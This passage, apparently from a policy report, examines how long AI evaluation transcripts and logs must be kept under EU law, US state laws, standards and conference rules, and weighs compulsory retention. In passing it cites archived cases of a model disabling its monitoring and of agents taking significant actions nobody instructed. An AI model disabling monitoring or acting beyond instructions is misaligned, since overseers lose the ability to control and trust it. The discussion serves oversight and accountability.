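(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So more than a third of such re-runs would produce no cases even if the model had not changed. The true rate is also very uncertain, because one case in 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

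The two sets of runs do not even suggest that the behaviour has become rarer. If the rate stayed the same, a single case among 2,000 runs is equally likely to fall in the first thousand or the second. For N clean new runs, the chance that the only case falls in the archived set is

1,000 / (1,000 + N)

This drops to 5% only when N reaches 19,000. If a re-run produces no cases of the behaviour in 1,000 runs, the investigator can be 95% confident that the current rate is below about 0.3%, but this does not refute the archived transcript. Someone who thinks the event never happened has to challenge the record, for example by finding a mistake in how the harness logged it.

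Some conclusions need only one case. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the model is so unlikely to succeed by luck. A genuine transcript of a model disabling its monitoring likewise proves that the model can do this, but doesn't show how often it will.

If the 1,000 archived runs covered 1,000 different tasks, repeatedly running the task on which the behaviour occurred is a better way to look for it again than repeating all 1,000 runs. The item record identifies that task. If the model misbehaves in 20% of attempts at it, twenty attempts have a 99% chance of showing at least one case.

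## What laws, standards and publishers require

An investigator can compare a new run with an archived one only if the original evaluator kept the item records, and few rules require that. Some rules require only a document describing the test. Others require a procedure that someone else could repeat or a result they could reproduce. An evaluator can often meet all three requirements without keeping any transcripts.

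### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software for hiring or credit decisions and the AI components of products such as medical devices. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, are the ones safety evaluators mostly test.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can request these logs, which mainly cover a system in use. Six months is a short time for an investigation; Anthropic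 found its January incident about seven months after the run.

The rule on documents is stricter. A provider must keep a system's technical documentation available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Annex IV of the Act says this documentation must include "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This comes closer to requiring transcripts than any other law discussed here. But the Act doesn't define a test log, so a provider might argue that a table of scores qualifies. The 10 years run from the system's launch, so they can end while people are still using it.

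None of this applies yet. According to the *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the start dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and to give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Article 53 sets no retention period, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for 10 years after the model goes on the market. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having *systemic risk*, the documentation must also describe the evaluation strategies, criteria and metrics in detail. A careful written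 description would satisfy all these documentation requirements.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but the European Commission presents it as a way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that every provider needs, and its chapter on safety and security covers the additional documentation for systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories have to keep detailed records of their safety work for at least 10 years and reports of serious incidents for at least five.

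The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also requires signatories to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation when they report on a new model to the AI Office. They must supply more if the Office asks later, so they need to keep the outputs. Five samples are enough to show what a typical transcript looks like but will usually miss rare behaviour. If one transcript in 100 shows a problem, the chance that five random ones include at least one such transcript is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). Signatories must also provide runs that matter for understanding a risk, but they choose those runs themselves.

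This chapter is also the only one of these legal texts that requires a repeatable result. Its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI testing bodies whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, notes this in a footnote to its *Best Practice* (2026). The chapter defines reproducibility much as the National Academies do, as getting consistent results, so a provider that still has the weights can meet the requirement by re-running the evaluation. The requirement is much harder to meet when a test involves human participants or the live internet. If the AI Office read it strictly, signatories would have a reason to prefer repeatable artificial tests over realistic ones that are hard to repeat.

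### State laws in the United States

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required large developers to record the tests and results behind their safety assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

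The governor signed this version in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of California's wording. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that does not contain the clause on replicable tests.

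From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must "retain the unredacted information for five years". This rule does not require them to keep transcripts that they never included in a published document.

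Suppose that a developer releases a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in January 2029. Under the earlier text, the developer would have kept its test records until January 2034. Under the final text, it keeps only the passages that it blacked out, until about January 2032 if the five years start at publication. (The law doesn't specify when they start.)

The earlier clause required a repeatable procedure and the results, so a developer could probably have met it with the tasks, settings and scores. It did not require developers to keep the model. Once the weights were gone, a third party could not have rerun the test, even with complete instructions.

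Enforcement of the retention requirement is weak. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the list of violations doesn't include a failure to retain information. It does include a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, so a developer that promises there to keep its transcripts for ten years could be fined for deleting them early. The state office that administers the law may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, which could include more detail about tests.

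California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same five-year rule for redacted information. The two laws differ in other ways; for example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits annually from 2028. Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask for the transcripts behind a safety claim, and the developer must provide everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

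The Illinois Act lets a developer require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises, and lets it restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the Act sets no such period for the records the auditor examined. If someone challenges the audit four years later, the report may be all that remains. By contrast, US auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, which normally include keeping such papers, so an auditor may find this requirement hard to reconcile with the limits on copying and retaining material.

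Few people will see the full audit report. The developer publishes a redacted copy, and state officials who ask for access may also receive a copy with permitted redactions. If officials obtain an unredacted copy, it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

### Standards and official guidance

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they follow it. They must keep documented information but can decide for how long. Under the standard's control on event logs, each organisation decides when to record events, which must at a minimum include when the system is in use, so a company could be certified without logging its tests.

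A more specific standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. In 2025, it was a draft, and national standards bodies were voting on it. European standards bodies planned to use it to support Article 12, so it will probably affect the logs of high-risk systems more than evaluation records.

In the United States, NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge", and adoption is voluntary. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a broader draft framework for testing AI systems. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October.

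The international network's *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and is meant for outside evaluators. It advises them to write down their objectives before they start and to document each change they make to a prompt or scoring rule between runs, including the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records are useful in an archive because someone who sees only the final protocol can't tell whether the evaluator tried two versions or fifty. But the guidance mainly covers capability tests graded by software or another model. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, adversarial testing of safeguards, and studies with human participants. It also refers evaluators of agents to other documents for much of what they need, although agent runs are among the hardest to repeat.

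The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA came closer to recommending preservation on 16 October 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should preserve the model's weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments "to the extent needed to investigate". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI.) If developers follow this advice, investigators could restart a model from a stored transcript, which those who examined the Hugging Face attack could not do. However, the advice applies only to incidents, and companies sometimes discover them months after the run.

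### Conferences and journals

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, requires authors to state in a submission checklist whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. They may answer no if they give a good reason. The conference does not require every paper to include code, but it expects a "reasonable avenue for reproducibility".

For closed models, the NeurIPS checklist accepts that access may be limited, for example to registered users, but says other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". It does not mention retired models, so a paper can meet this requirement at submission and fail it six months later because the provider has retired the model. Stored transcripts would still let readers verify the scores, even if they could not reproduce the run. NeurIPS could require transcripts whenever a main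 result depends on a model that the authors do not control, which would be a modest change.

ACM offers badges for research artifacts but imposes no general requirement. For *Artifacts Available*, authors must put relevant material in a public archive that has a plan for permanent access, so a personal website does not count. The material can be as little as the data behind the figures. For *Artifacts Evaluated*, reviewers check that the package is documented, complete and able to run. A package can count as complete without closed models, since "proprietary artifacts need not be included", but authors must explain how to obtain them.

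Those instructions become useless when the provider retires the model, but the badge stays on the paper. A reader may take the badge to mean that the package still runs, when it only shows that the package ran for the reviewers. ACM's rules also ask for substitutes for proprietary data, so that others can see the analysis work. Recorded model replies would be a very good substitute, since the program could read them from a file when the endpoint is no longer available.

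These checks would help, because authors often overlook gaps in their own files, as Angermeir and colleagues found.

### The arguments over compulsory retention

The main argument for a legal duty to keep evaluation records is that developers would otherwise decide what evidence about their own products survives. They learn the results first and can delete embarrassing transcripts before anyone else knows they exist. A common rule would also protect developers who keep good records from competitors who save effort by keeping none. Since nobody knows in advance which run will matter, a duty that starts only after an incident may begin when the relevant records are already gone.

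Storage cost is a weak objection to archiving for large companies. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 100,000 tokens of four bytes each, they would fill about 192 terabytes. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, three copies would cost about $11,500 a month, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Running the archive costs more, because someone has to remove passwords, answer requests to delete personal data and keep intruders out. A university group with two staff would find this difficult, so a law could exempt small evaluators or fund a shared archive.

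Secrecy is a better argument against publishing transcripts than against keeping them, because a law can require a developer to retain records while limiting who reads them, for example by allowing only on-site reading or requiring a sealed deposit. Stored records can still leak, however, and the risk grows the longer they are kept.

Retention can also conflict with privacy. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. Most evaluations contain no customer conversations, but a study with human participants could create the same conflict.

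Legal exposure is a harder objection to compulsory archiving. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. A company must stop deleting records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but until then it can usually delete them on a routine schedule, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend keeping them only briefly. Compulsory archiving would remove that option. Managers might then avoid tests whose results could later hurt the company, and the public would know less than before.

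A duty to keep test records should come with a duty to test, as it does in the EU for systemic-risk models. Legislators could also limit how litigants use these records. US aviation law restricts access to cockpit voice recordings in lawsuits, while accident investigators can hear them in full. If AI law did the same, people harmed by a model might not get the best evidence of what its developer knew.

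A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. Developers could delete routine debugging runs but would have to keep the transcripts of any evaluation they cite in a decision to release a model or in a public safety claim. This would not cover an incident hidden in an ordinary test, like those at Anthropic, so it would be sensible to also require developers to keep all other agent runs for a shorter period, perhaps two years.

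### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who keeps what | For how long | Who may see it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk documentation | Providers: technical documentation, including test logs | 10 years from launch | National authorities | A document, with logs |
| AI Act, high-risk logs | Providers: automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Authorities on request | A record of events |
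| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers: description of tests and results | 10 years for an EU representative's copy | AI Office and national authorities | A document |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories: safety records, with samples of outputs for the AI Office | At least 10 years for the records | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | A repeatable result |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced) | Large developers: tests and results | Deployment plus five years | Nobody specified | A repeatable procedure |
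| RAISE Act, final text, and SB 53 | Developers: what they redacted from published documents | Five years | Nobody specified; the public sees the redacted version | A document |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers: full audit report | Deployment plus five years | State officials and the public, with redactions | A document |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it: documents, and logs of systems in use | They decide | Certifiers | A document |
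| AI 800-2 and the network's guidance | Evaluators who choose to follow them: protocol and changes | No general period | Whoever the evaluator shares it with | A repeatable procedure |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors: enough detail to reproduce or verify | No period | Readers | A repeatable procedure, or a way to verify the result |
| ACM badges | Authors who apply: code and data | Permanently, for the availability badge | Anyone | Depends on the badge; for some, a repeatable result |

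The longest legal retention periods mostly apply to descriptions of tests. The EU's rule on test logs is an exception, but it covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that safety evaluators usually test. The one rule written specifically for raw logs allows deletion after six months. No binding rule requires a developer to keep a retired model. The laws apply to developers and providers, so an independent evaluator such as METR can generally delete its transcripts whenever its contracts allow. A developer could therefore comply with every American law in the table and, five years from now, have all its evaluation reports but no transcripts to check them against.
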